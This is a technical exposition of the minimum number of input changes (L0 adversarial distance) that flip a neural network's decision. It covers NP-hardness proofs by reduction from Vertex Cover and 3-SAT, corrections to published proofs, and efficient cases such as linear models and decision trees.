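# Finding the Fewest Input Changes That Flip a Neural Network's Decision: NP-Hardness and Approximate Certification

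## What does it mean to change the fewest inputs that flip a decision?

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For a greyscale photograph, the numbers are the brightness values of the pixels, scaled to between 0 and 1. For a loan application, they might be income, age and outstanding debt. A neural network classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score.

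A small change to an input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can change the label such a network assigns. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classifiers and point out that what counts as a small change depends on the distance used. One such distance, L0, is the number of coordinates (entries in the list) in which two inputs differ, regardless of the size of each difference.

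For a given classifier and input, the minimum adversarial L0 distance, written k*, is the smallest number of coordinates one can change, each to any value in its allowed range, to make the classifier return a different label. If changing a single pixel of an image never flips the label but changing some pair of pixels does, k* is 2. The maximum safe radius is the largest number of changes that can never flip the label, which is k* minus 1, or 1 in this example.

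The maximum safe radius can differ by one even between versions of the same paper. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define the safe region as all inputs at a distance strictly less than d, which makes the maximum safe radius k*. A shorter version by Ruan and colleagues uses "at most d", which makes the radius k* minus 1. The algorithm in both versions follows the "at most d" definition.

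A second convention concerns inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. If the goal is misclassification, these inputs need no change, so, as Carlini and Wagner note, a classifier with 80% accuracy has a distance of 0 on a fifth of its inputs. If the goal is to flip the decision, whether or not it was correct, k* is always at least 1. Both goals give the same distance on every input that the classifier labels correctly.

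### Counting changes and measuring them

Most work on adversarial examples uses other distances. L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the size of the largest single change. Two alterations to a 28 × 28 greyscale image, which has 784 pixels, show how much the distances can differ. In the second row, every pixel moves by one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

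| Alteration | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel moves by 1/255 | 784 | 3.07 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

An attacker with a small L∞ budget can change every coordinate of the input, but only slightly. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3, a large image classifier, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change no one can see. An attacker with an L0 budget of k can instead change up to k coordinates by any amount. A guarantee against one attacker is therefore of little use against the other.

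The so-called L0 norm, the number of non-zero entries in a vector, is not a norm. Doubling a vector must double its norm, but doubling (0.3, 0, 0) leaves the count at 1. The number of entries in which two vectors differ is still a valid distance, called the Hamming distance in coding theory.

The set of inputs within L0 distance k of a given input is not convex, unlike the corresponding sets for L1, L2 and L∞. With a budget of one change, for example, we can alter either the first pixel or the second, but the image halfway between those two results differs from the original in both pixels and so exceeds the budget. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, describe the set as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of k coordinates to change. With three coordinates and a budget of two, there are three pieces, each a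 plane through the original point. For a 28 × 28 image and a budget of five, there are about 2.4 × 10¹², according to Deng, He and colleagues (2026) in *FocusBranch*, a study of verification against few-pixel changes.

In a colour image, an input can mean either a pixel or one of the three numbers each pixel holds, for red, green and blue. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three numbers differs, because they do not think it meaningful to let an attacker alter one colour plane but not another. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also count pixels, so allowing t pixels to change allows 3t numbers to change. The attack in *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) can alter each number separately, which gives 3,072 changeable inputs for a 32 × 32 colour image. An attack that changes 24 numbers may change as few as 8 pixels or as many as 24. For any given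 image, the minimum in numbers is between one and three times the minimum in pixels, so results from the two ways of counting are comparable only to within a factor of three.

### Where a handful of changes matters

The standard physical example is a sticker or vandalism on a road sign. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) cites work in which light vandalism to a stop sign could make a vehicle miss it. In their shorter version, Ruan and colleagues hypothesise that L0 distance is a good proxy for such attacks, because the sticker changes only one part of the scene. The match is loose, because a sticker covers a connected patch that may contain hundreds of pixels, while an L0 budget is usually very small but lets the changed pixels lie anywhere.

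Ruan and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly all of the 349 participants could still recognise an image when fewer than 5.61% of its pixels had changed, which is 44 pixels on a 28 × 28 digit. If a classifier changes its answer after three or four pixels change, it is failing on an image that a person would read easily.

Counting changes suits records with named fields better, since the fields often differ in kind and there is no natural way to add a change in age to a change in income. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) treat the smallest number of changes that flips a decision as an explanation of it. In their example, an automatic system rejects a paper, and its author asks for the smallest revision that would have led to acceptance. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note that an attacker who replaces up to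 t words of a sentence faces the same problem as one who changes t pixels, provided that the system turns each word into its own block of numbers.

### Two kinds of evidence

Suppose someone produces an adversarial example with seven changed pixels. Anyone can confirm that k* is at most 7 by running the classifier once on the altered image. This upper bound doesn't show whether six changes, or two, would have been enough. A failed search for a smaller example doesn't rule one out either, because the search may have missed it. Cinà and colleagues criticize existing sparse attacks for this reason, since attacks that stop at unnecessarily large perturbations make networks look more robust than they are.

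A lower bound, or certificate, has to cover every choice of coordinates and every value they might take. If a proof shows that no change of up to six pixels flips the decision, then k* is at least 7, and together with the example above, this means k* is exactly 7. Usually the two bounds do not meet, which leaves a range of budgets for which nobody knows whether the input is safe.

Such proofs use the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is positive at the original input, and the decision flips when it falls below zero. At exactly zero there is a tie, and papers differ on how to treat it. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains that a positive lower bound on the margin over all allowed changes is enough to certify an input, so the exact minimum is not needed.

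A program that looks for such proofs is called a verifier. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every input it declares robust is robust, and complete if it declares every robust input robust. Neither property is much use alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound because it never declares an input robust. A program that searches for adversarial examples and declares the input robust whenever it finds none is complete in this sense, because robust inputs have no adversarial examples, but it can also declare an input robust when the search has missed one. In practice, "complete verifier" usually means one that is also sound and that settles every case given enough time. The usual design computes a quick lower bound on the margin, splits the problem into smaller ones wherever that bound is too weak, and repeats. *Rethinking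 Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that solving hard cases within a reasonable computing budget often remains infeasible.

Even a sound verifier proves something about an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas deployed networks round. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. For a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding probably matters most where the proven margin is very close to zero.

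### The case that sorting solves

For a linear classifier both bounds come out of one short calculation. Take two classes and a margin that is a weighted sum of the inputs,

m(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where every xᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Consider one coordinate on its own. If its weight is positive, the most damaging change is to set it to 0, which lowers the margin by wᵢxᵢ. If its weight is negative, the most damaging change is to set it to 1, which lowers the margin by |wᵢ|(1 − xᵢ). Here is an example with b = 6, for which the margin at the original input is 4.8.

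| Coordinate | Weight | Current value | Most damaging value | Drop in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | −5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The drops, from largest to smallest, are 2.7, 1.8, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. Changing coordinate 2 lowers the margin from 4.8 to 2.1. Also changing coordinate 3 lowers it to 0.3, and adding coordinate 4 lowers it to −0.7. The decision flips at the third change, so k* is 3 and the maximum safe radius is 2.

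This attack also proves that three is the fewest changes that can flip the decision. The terms of the sum do not affect one another, so the most that any set of changes can lower the sum is the total of their separate drops. Even the two largest drops together leave 0.3, so no pair of changes is enough. The altered input (0.2, 1, 0, 1, 0.5) shows that three changes are.

Sorting by the drop rather than the weight matters because coordinates 4 and 1 have the largest weights but little room to move in the harmful direction. Changing coordinates in order of weight would still leave a margin of 0.3 after three changes (4, 1 and 2), so a fourth would be needed.

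The method also handles more than two classes if we repeat the calculation against each rival class and keep the smallest answer. When the budget counts colour pixels, we add up the three drops within each pixel before sorting. Barceló and colleagues give the version for inputs that are either 0 or 1, where the only way to change a coordinate is to flip it. The calculation takes little more time than sorting a list, and verifiers for neural networks use the same sorted sum as a component.

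### When changes interact

A ReLU network is piecewise linear rather than linear. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so its output is zero unless z is positive, in which case the unit is active. The network follows one linear formula as long as the same units are active, and the formula changes when a unit becomes active or inactive.

One such unit is enough to defeat sorting. Let the margin be

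m(x₁, x₂) = 0.5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and start from (0, 0), where the margin is 0.5. Raise x₁ as far as it will go, to 1. The sum inside the unit reaches 0, the unit outputs 0, and the margin has not moved. The same happens with x₂. Each coordinate has a largest individual drop of zero, and a sorted list of zeros suggests that the input is perfectly safe. Set both to 1, however, and the unit outputs 1, the margin falls to −0.5 and the decision flips. Here k* is 2.

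Suppose the margin also contains −0.2x₃ − 0.2x₄ − 0.2x₅, with all three inputs starting at 0. Changing any one of them lowers the margin by 0.2, which puts all three at the top of the list. Changing all three lowers the margin to −0.1 and flips the decision, so sorting finds an adversarial example with three changes and misses the one with two.

The sum of the individual drops can also overestimate the joint drop. Suppose the margin is 0.5 − 0.4·max(x₁, x₂), which a ReLU network can compute. Changing either input alone lowers the margin by 0.4. These drops sum to 0.8, enough to flip the decision, but changing both inputs lowers the margin only to 0.1. For a general network, the sum of individual drops is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the joint drop.

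The number of pixel combinations to examine grows quickly with the number of pixels that may change. A 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, which is manageable, but it has trillions of sets of five.

### The vocabulary of hardness

We can use complexity theory to study whether a cleverer method could avoid this growth. The theory describes how the time needed to solve a problem increases with its size. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³, rather than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. Complexity theory deals mostly with yes/no questions, so Barceló and colleagues ask whether, given a classifier, an input and a number k, changing at most k coordinates can flip the decision. A fast algorithm for this question could also be used to find k* quickly. For a 784-pixel image, it would need to run only about ten times,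 halving the range of candidates each time.

NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that one can check efficiently, though the proof may be hard to find. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, the question above is in NP because an adversarial example proves the "yes". coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. The question "is this input robust to every change of k coordinates?" is in coNP because one adversarial example proves the "no".

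A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast method for B yields a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists (P ≠ NP). Barceló and colleagues prove that the minimum-change question is NP-complete for ReLU networks by reducing a graph problem to it, and show that sorting solves it efficiently for linear classifiers.

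NP-hardness is a worst-case result. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no efficient algorithm handles every network and input, but some may still do well on many of them. Robustness can also be harder to prove than an attack. Running the classifier once is enough to check a claimed attack, but if NP ≠ coNP, as most researchers also believe, some networks are robust on some inputs but have no short proof of that robustness.

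An approximate answer may be good enough. An algorithm has an approximation ratio of 2 for this problem if the number of changes it returns is never more than twice k*, so if k* is 6, the answer lies between 6 and 12. The ratio must be proven in advance for all inputs, so an attack's success at finding small adversarial examples on a benchmark does not establish one. Some NP-hard problems have efficient algorithms with a ratio close to 1, but for others no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a very large ratio unless P = NP.

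## Why is finding the smallest set of changes NP-hard?

We can prove that a problem is NP-hard by translating another NP-hard problem into it. For the minimum adversarial L0 distance, k*, Vertex Cover is a convenient choice. A graph consists of points (vertices) and lines that join some pairs of them (edges). A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. If the vertices are street corners and the edges are streets, guards posted at the corners in a vertex cover can watch every street. The Vertex Cover problem is to decide whether a graph has a cover of at most k vertices, and it is NP-complete.

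Barceló and colleagues reduce Vertex Cover to the minimum-change question for networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1. A variant of their reduction lets each input take any value between 0 and 1, as pixels do, and needs only one hidden layer.

### Turning a graph into a network

Take a graph with n vertices and at least one edge. The network has one input for each vertex, with values between 0 and 1, and one hidden ReLU unit for each edge. The unit for the edge between vertices u and v outputs max(0, 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ), and the network adds up these outputs:

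g(x) = Σ max(0, 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ), with one term for each edge uv.

The margin is g(x) − 1/2, so the decision flips when g(x) falls below 1/2. Every coordinate of the original input is 0. Every hidden unit therefore outputs 1, so g(x) equals the number of edges and the margin is positive.

If the graph has a vertex cover of k vertices, changing only the inputs for those vertices from 0 to 1 flips the decision. Every edge then has at least one end with the value 1, so 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ is never positive. All the hidden units therefore output 0, so g is 0 and the decision flips. Hence k* is at most the size of the smallest vertex cover.

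Conversely, consider any change to k inputs that flips the decision. If an edge had neither of its ends among the changed inputs, both ends would still be 0 and the unit for that edge would output 1. No unit outputs a negative number, so g would be at least 1 and the decision would not flip. Every edge must therefore have an end among the changed inputs, which makes them a vertex cover. So k* is at least the size of the smallest vertex cover, and the two numbers are equal.

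Writing down the network takes little more time than reading the graph. An efficient algorithm for computing k* would therefore solve Vertex Cover and every other problem in NP efficiently.

The argument does not depend on ties or rounding, because the margin is at least 1/2 if the changed inputs miss an edge and −1/2 if they form a cover and are all 1. It also holds whether the budget counts individual numbers or colour pixels, because a network can use only the red value of each pixel.

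The network is also very simple. Each hidden unit reads two inputs, and all the weights are −1, 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for reachability, the problem of deciding whether any input in an allowed range can produce an output in an allowed range. Reachability is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also remains NP-hard when the weights and biases can take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. They note that practical networks easily meet these conditions, although a worst-case result doesn't mean that any particular trained network is hard to analyse.

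### A ring of five vertices

The smallest interesting example is a ring of five vertices, with edges 1-2, 2-3, 3-4, 4-5 and 5-1. The network has five inputs and five hidden units. Here is what happens as inputs 1, 3 and 4 go from 0 to 1.

| Inputs set to 1 | Edges with no changed end | g(x) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 23, 34, 45, 51 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 23, 34, 45 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 45 | 1 | 0.5 |
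| 1, 3 and 4 | None | 0 | −0.5 |

Three changes flip the decision, so k* is at most 3. Each vertex touches only two edges, so two vertices cover at most four of the five edges, and no pair of changes can flip the decision. Therefore k* is exactly 3, and the maximum safe radius is 2.

Counting edges is enough to prove the lower bound for the ring, but on other graphs it often gives a bound that is too low. A triangle with one extra vertex attached to each corner, for example, has six edges, and each corner touches three of them, so counting shows only that a cover needs at least two vertices. The smallest cover has three, because each of the three attached edges needs a vertex of its own. Nobody knows an efficient method that finds the size of the smallest cover for every graph.

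### A short proof that an attack exists

The reduction from Vertex Cover shows that the minimum-change question is NP-hard. To be NP-complete, it must also belong to NP, which means that every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, an adversarial example is such a proof. When the inputs are real numbers, writing down the example might take a very long or even infinite string of digits, and checking it could then take too long.

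In *Reluplex*, a paper about a verifier for ReLU networks, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that reachability is in NP because one can guess an input and run the network on it. Sälzer and Lange point out that this argument doesn't limit the length of the guess. In their own proof, they instead guess which hidden units are active, which takes one bit per unit.

Their approach extends easily to a budget of k changed coordinates. Assume that the weights and the original input are rational numbers, so that we can write them down exactly. The procedure is as follows:

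1. Guess which k coordinates may change, which rival class will win, and which hidden units will be active.
2. Keep every other coordinate at its original value, and let the chosen ones range between 0 and 1.
3. For each unit guessed to be active, require its weighted sum z to be at least 0 and use z as its output. For each unit guessed to be inactive, require z to be at most 0 and use 0 as its output.
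4. Find the smallest possible margin over the rival class. If it is below zero, the answer is "yes".

After step 3, every output is a linear function of the inputs and every requirement is a linear inequality. Step 4 is therefore a linear programme (minimising a linear expression subject to linear constraints), which efficient algorithms can solve. If an adversarial example exists, guessing its changed coordinates, its winning class and its active units leads to a "yes". Conversely, every solution of the linear programme is a real adversarial example, because the constraints force each unit to output what it would in the network.

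In the ring of five vertices, suppose we guess that inputs 1, 3 and 4 change and that no hidden unit is active. The constraints for the five edges become x₁ ≥ 1, x₃ ≥ 1, x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1, x₄ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≥ 1 again. The only solution within the allowed range is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), where the margin is −0.5. This guess alone shows that k* is at most 3.

We can also go back to using the adversarial example as the proof. If a linear programme with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with only polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange use this fact to show that whenever a suitable input exists, so does one with polynomially many digits. The guess that Katz and colleagues make is therefore valid, although their paper does not show why.

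The minimum-change question for ReLU networks is therefore NP-complete. Certification is the same question with the yes and no answers swapped, so it is coNP-complete by definition.

One correct guess proves that an attack exists, but proving by this method that none exists requires ruling out every guess. For the ring and a budget of two, there are 10 pairs of inputs and 32 ways to label the five units active or inactive, so there are 320 linear programmes to check. In general, the number of linear programmes is the number of coordinate sets times 2^h, where h is the number of hidden units. Better methods skip most of these cases.

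### Which inputs to change, and what to change them to

The guess in step 1 includes a set of coordinates and a pattern of active units, and the pattern limits the values those coordinates can take. Choosing the coordinates can be hard even when the best values are obvious, and so can finding the values once the coordinates are chosen.

In the Vertex Cover network, raising an input never increases g, so the best value for any changed input is 1. Setting all the inputs to 1 always produces an adversarial example, so finding one is easy. The only hard part is choosing which inputs to leave unchanged.

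Other distances avoid this difficulty. A linear programme can find the smallest L1 change that brings g down to 1/2 in the same network. It minimises the sum of the inputs, using one variable per edge that must be at least 0 and at least 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ, and it requires these variables to add up to at most 1/2. For the ring, one solution raises all five inputs to 0.45. Each hidden unit then outputs 0.1 and g is exactly 1/2, so going very slightly further flips the decision. The total change is about 2.25, compared with 3 when inputs 1, 3 and 4 go to 1. This point is also the nearest in L2 and L∞, but it changes all five inputs, so its L0 distance is the largest possible.

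The problem is still NP-hard when the attacker may change every coordinate (k = n) and so doesn't have to choose which ones to change. The question is then whether any input with values between 0 and 1 flips the decision. The usual proof starts from 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", each with three variables or negated variables. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

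Katz and colleagues represent true as 1 and false as 0, and a negated variable as 1 − x. If the three entries in a clause have values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. It then adds up the results for all the clauses. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when some input made of 0s and 1s brings this total up to the number of clauses.

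But the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the proof has to exclude those. For each input x, Katz and colleagues add the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), where ε is a very small number, and require its value to lie between 0 and ε. They claim that only values of x within ε of 0 or 1 meet this requirement. Sälzer and Lange (2021) show in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that this is wrong. For example, the expression is 0 at x = 2ε, which is allowed. If ε is at most 1/2, every x between 0 and 1 meets the requirement.

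This error breaks the reduction. The formula made up of all eight clauses that use each of three variables once, negated or not, is unsatisfiable, because each of the eight assignments makes exactly one clause false. But if all three inputs are 1/2, every entry in every clause is also 1/2, so each clause sums to 3/2 and the network counts all eight as true. The additional requirements also hold, so the construction gives the answer "yes" for an unsatisfiable formula.

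Sälzer and Lange repair the proof by replacing the faulty expression with

max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1, and requiring it to be 0. They note that Katz and colleagues fixed this part of the proof in a slightly different way in an extended version of their paper.

The repaired proof places separate requirements on several outputs, whereas a classifier's decision depends on the margin alone. We can combine the requirements into one number. For a formula with m clauses, each with three different variables, let

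h(x) = Σ max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) + m · Σ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ).

The first sum runs over the clauses and the second over the inputs. Let the margin be h(x) − 1/2. The starting input has every coordinate at 1/2, where h is large. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute h because min(x, 1 − x) equals x − max(0, 2x − 1) for x between 0 and 1.

A satisfying assignment makes both sums 0, so the decision flips. If no satisfying assignment exists, take any input and round each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1. Rounding xᵢ moves it by min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ). Each variable appears in at most m clauses, so this raises the first sum by at most m times that distance, and it lowers the other part of h by exactly m times that distance. Rounding therefore never increases h. After rounding, at least one clause is false, so h is at least 1, and it was at least 1 before rounding too. The decision can therefore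 flip if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment.

This kind of hardness affects the other distances as well. All inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1 lie within an L∞ distance of 1/2 and an L1 distance of n/2 from the starting point, so certification for those distances is also coNP-complete. L0 adds the difficulty of choosing which coordinates to change. Barceló and colleagues separate the two difficulties in a similar way for inputs whose coordinates are 0 or 1, showing that even if we are told which coordinates stay fixed, checking that no setting of the others changes the decision is coNP-complete.

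An attacker on an image classifier is often in a situation closer to the Vertex Cover network, because it is usually easy to flip the decision by changing enough pixels but hard to do so by changing only a few. A verifier has to deal with both the difficulty of finding any change that flips the decision and the difficulty of using few pixels.

In practice, a verifier can examine far fewer cases than the worst case requires, but it does not always finish. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns of active and inactive units. The verifier proved one safety property for 41 networks, using about 1.5 million case splits and more than four days of computing time in total. It ran out of time on four others.

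### What the published proofs establish

Ruan and colleagues claim in the longer version of their paper that computing the maximum safe radius for L0 is NP-hard. The shorter version, published at IJCAI in 2019, refers readers to an appendix of the longer one for the proof. In the same theorem, they also claim that an algorithm can solve the problem in time proportional to (1 + 1/ε)ⁿ, where ε is the error tolerance for each coordinate.

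The proof supports only the claim about running time. It considers a grid search that tries every set of coordinates and, for each set of d coordinates, every combination of 1/ε values per coordinate. The number of times this search runs the network is

Σ C(n, d) · (1/ε)ᵈ = (1 + 1/ε)ⁿ − 1,

where d goes from 1 to n and C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d coordinates out of n. (The paper leaves out the −1, which makes no practical difference.) With 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, a value from the paper's experiments, the search would run the network about 10⁵⁴⁸ times.

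One slow search does not prove that every algorithm is slow. The count of grid search steps does not use any property of the network, so it also applies to a linear classifier, which is a network without hidden layers. Grid search would take the same huge number of steps there, even though sorting finds k* quickly. If this count proved NP-hardness, it would do so for linear classifiers too. Sorting would then solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

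The longer paper has at least two versions, and both contain this proof. The claim is true, as the Vertex Cover reduction shows, but the appendix does not prove it.

Ruan and colleagues also conclude that L0 is harder than L1 or L2, because grid search needs only (1/ε)ⁿ steps for those distances. They are again comparing running times of a single algorithm. For ReLU networks in general, the yes/no questions for L0, L1 and L∞ are all NP-complete, so none of them is harder than the others in this sense. The conclusion is still partly right, because in the Vertex Cover networks L0 is hard and L1 is easy.

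Three of the same researchers, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, give another NP-completeness proof in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), this time for reachability rather than the number of changed coordinates. Sälzer and Lange found a mistake in this proof too. The proof reduces from 3-SAT and uses the signs of numbers to represent true and false, but two numbers with the same sign can behave differently in a sum. For example, adding 2 to −3 and to −1 gives −1 and 1. The network can therefore have solutions that do not correspond to any satisfying assignment. Reachability is still NP-complete, as Sälzer and Lange's own proof establishes.

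Barceló and colleagues published the result closest to the L0 problem. They call the minimum-change question for 0/1 inputs Minimum Change Required, and they prove that it is NP-hard by writing the condition for a vertex cover as a logical formula, "u or v" for every edge uv, and showing how ReLU units can compute the logical operations. NOT becomes max(0, 1 − x), and AND of several inputs becomes max(0, sum of the inputs − (number of inputs − 1)). "Neither u nor v" therefore becomes max(0, 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ), which is the hidden unit for an edge in the network above.

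The theorem of Barceló and colleagues covers only inputs of 0 and 1, and its proof does not automatically extend to values in between. In the failed construction in *Reluplex*, for example, setting every input to 1/2 made an unsatisfiable formula look satisfied. The network that Barceló and colleagues build does not have this problem. If both ends of an edge stay at 0, the part of the network for that edge outputs 0. The final AND then also outputs 0, because none of the other parts can output more than 1, and the decision does not flip. An attacker therefore cannot use intermediate values to flip the decision with fewer changes.

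Some papers on sparse attacks, including *σ-zero*, cite a different result for the hardness of the problem: *Adaptive Greedy Approximations* by Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda (1997). That paper is about signal approximation rather than classifiers. The task is to combine at most k vectors from a large collection so that the result is as close as possible to a target vector. Once the k vectors are chosen, ordinary least squares finds the best coefficients quickly, so all the difficulty is in choosing the vectors, as in the Vertex Cover network.

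Applying the 1997 result to neural networks takes extra steps. Since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), one hidden layer of ReLU units can add up the absolute errors of such an approximation, with the coefficients as inputs. If the decision flips when the total error is small enough, the smallest number of changes from an all-zero input equals the smallest number of vectors that give a good enough approximation. A hardness proof along these lines would also have to keep the coefficients within the inputs' allowed range. Citing the 1997 paper alone leaves these steps out, whereas the theorem of Barceló and colleagues is already about changing a classifier's decision.

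## For which models and budgets does the problem become easy?

The hardness proofs for k* use ReLU networks and put no limit on the budget k. Some simpler classifiers have fast exact algorithms, and a small budget leaves fewer sets of coordinates to check.

### Decision trees

A decision tree checks one condition at a time, and each result leads to another test or to a decision. Suppose a bank's tree first rejects any applicant whose income is 30,000 or less. It then approves any remaining applicant whose debts are 10,000 or less. It approves the rest only if they have held their job for at least five years. An applicant with a low income, large debts and a new job fails at the first test.

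To find k*, we work upwards from the bottom of the tree. The cost of a question is the smallest number of answers that must change, from that question onwards, to reach the opposite decision. A final decision costs 0 if it is the opposite one and infinity if it is not. For a question,

cost = min(cost after the input's own answer, 1 + cost after the other answer).

Approval is one change away from the job question, and also from the debt question, because changing the answer there leads straight to approval. At the income question, the applicant's own answer leads only to rejection. Switching to the other answer is one change, and reaching approval from there takes one more, so k* is 2.

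Barceló and colleagues show that this method works for free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees with 0/1 inputs except that several branches can lead to the same node. "Free" means that no path tests the same coordinate twice. Without this condition, the path with the fewest changes might require a coordinate to be both 0 and 1. The problem is then NP-hard, because a small diagram can check the clauses of a 3-SAT formula one after another.

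For real-valued inputs, *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats each leaf of a tree as a box, with an allowed range for each coordinate. The L0 distance from the input to a box is the number of coordinates outside their ranges. The smallest distance to a leaf with a different label is k*, and finding it takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the number of coordinates.

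*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reports that the smallest-change problem is intractable for decision lists, although it is easy for trees. A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. Vertex Cover again reduces to the problem. The list has a rule "if xᵤ = 0 and xᵥ = 0, answer A" for every edge uv, and ends with "otherwise, answer B". If every coordinate starts at 0, the answer changes to B exactly when the changed coordinates form a vertex cover.

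### Sums of small trees

A decision stump is a decision tree with a single split. Wang and colleagues study classifiers that add up the outputs of many stumps. Stumps that test the same coordinate combine into one step function, so the margin is a sum of functions of one coordinate each. We can therefore find the largest drop that each coordinate can cause, sort the drops and add them up, as for a linear classifier. With T stumps and d coordinates, this takes time proportional to T + d log d.

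The problem is hard for the same classifiers under L1, L2 and every other Lp distance with p strictly between 0 and infinity. Wang and colleagues prove this by reduction from Knapsack, the problem of choosing items with a total value of at least D and a total weight of at most C. Each item becomes a stump, with the distance to the stump's threshold representing the item's weight and the drop in margin representing its value. With an L0 budget, every item weighs the same, so taking the most valuable ones is optimal. With an L∞ budget, each coordinate can move the full distance regardless of the others.

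Their proof has a small error when a set of items is worth exactly D. Such a set solves the Knapsack problem but brings the margin only to 0, and the proof requires a negative margin. If the values are whole numbers, we can fix this by using D − 1/2 in the margin and letting each stump switch at its threshold rather than just beyond it.

In the Vertex Cover networks, L0 was hard and L1 was easy. The reverse is true for sums of stumps, so neither distance is harder for every kind of model.

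The L0 problem becomes NP-hard again once trees have two levels of questions. In the Vertex Cover network, we can replace the hidden unit for each edge uv with a tree that outputs 1 if xᵤ and xᵥ are both below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The rest of the argument stays the same. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves NP-hardness for every distance. The proof turns each clause of a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a tree that outputs −m if the clause is false and 1 if it is true. The sum of the trees' outputs is positive exactly when every clause is true, so even finding some input that flips the decision is NP-hard.

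Kantchelian and colleagues also solve the search problem exactly by writing it as a mixed integer linear programme (a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers). This method can minimise L0. It takes exponential time in the worst case, but they report acceptable running times on common tree ensembles.

The problem is also easy with only a few trees, as Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) show in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* One way to solve it is to try every combination of one leaf per tree and intersect the leaves' boxes. Each combination determines a decision, and the number of changes needed to reach it is the number of input coordinates that fall outside the intersection. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, but 100 such trees give 10²⁰⁰.

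### Two linear models

Bassan and colleagues also prove that combining just two linear models makes the problem NP-hard. Suppose all inputs start at 0 and can rise to 1, the decision flips only if both models reach their thresholds, and the budget is two changes.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in first model | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Weight in second model | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

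Inputs 3 and 4 are the best pair for the first model, but they add only 5 to the second. Each input's two weights sum to 10, so two changes can add at most 20 to the two models combined, and the thresholds also sum to 20. Both changed inputs must therefore reach 1, and their weights in the first model must sum to exactly 11. Only inputs 2 and 3 do this. With longer lists and larger budgets, the task is to find k numbers with a given total, a version of the NP-complete problem Subset Sum.

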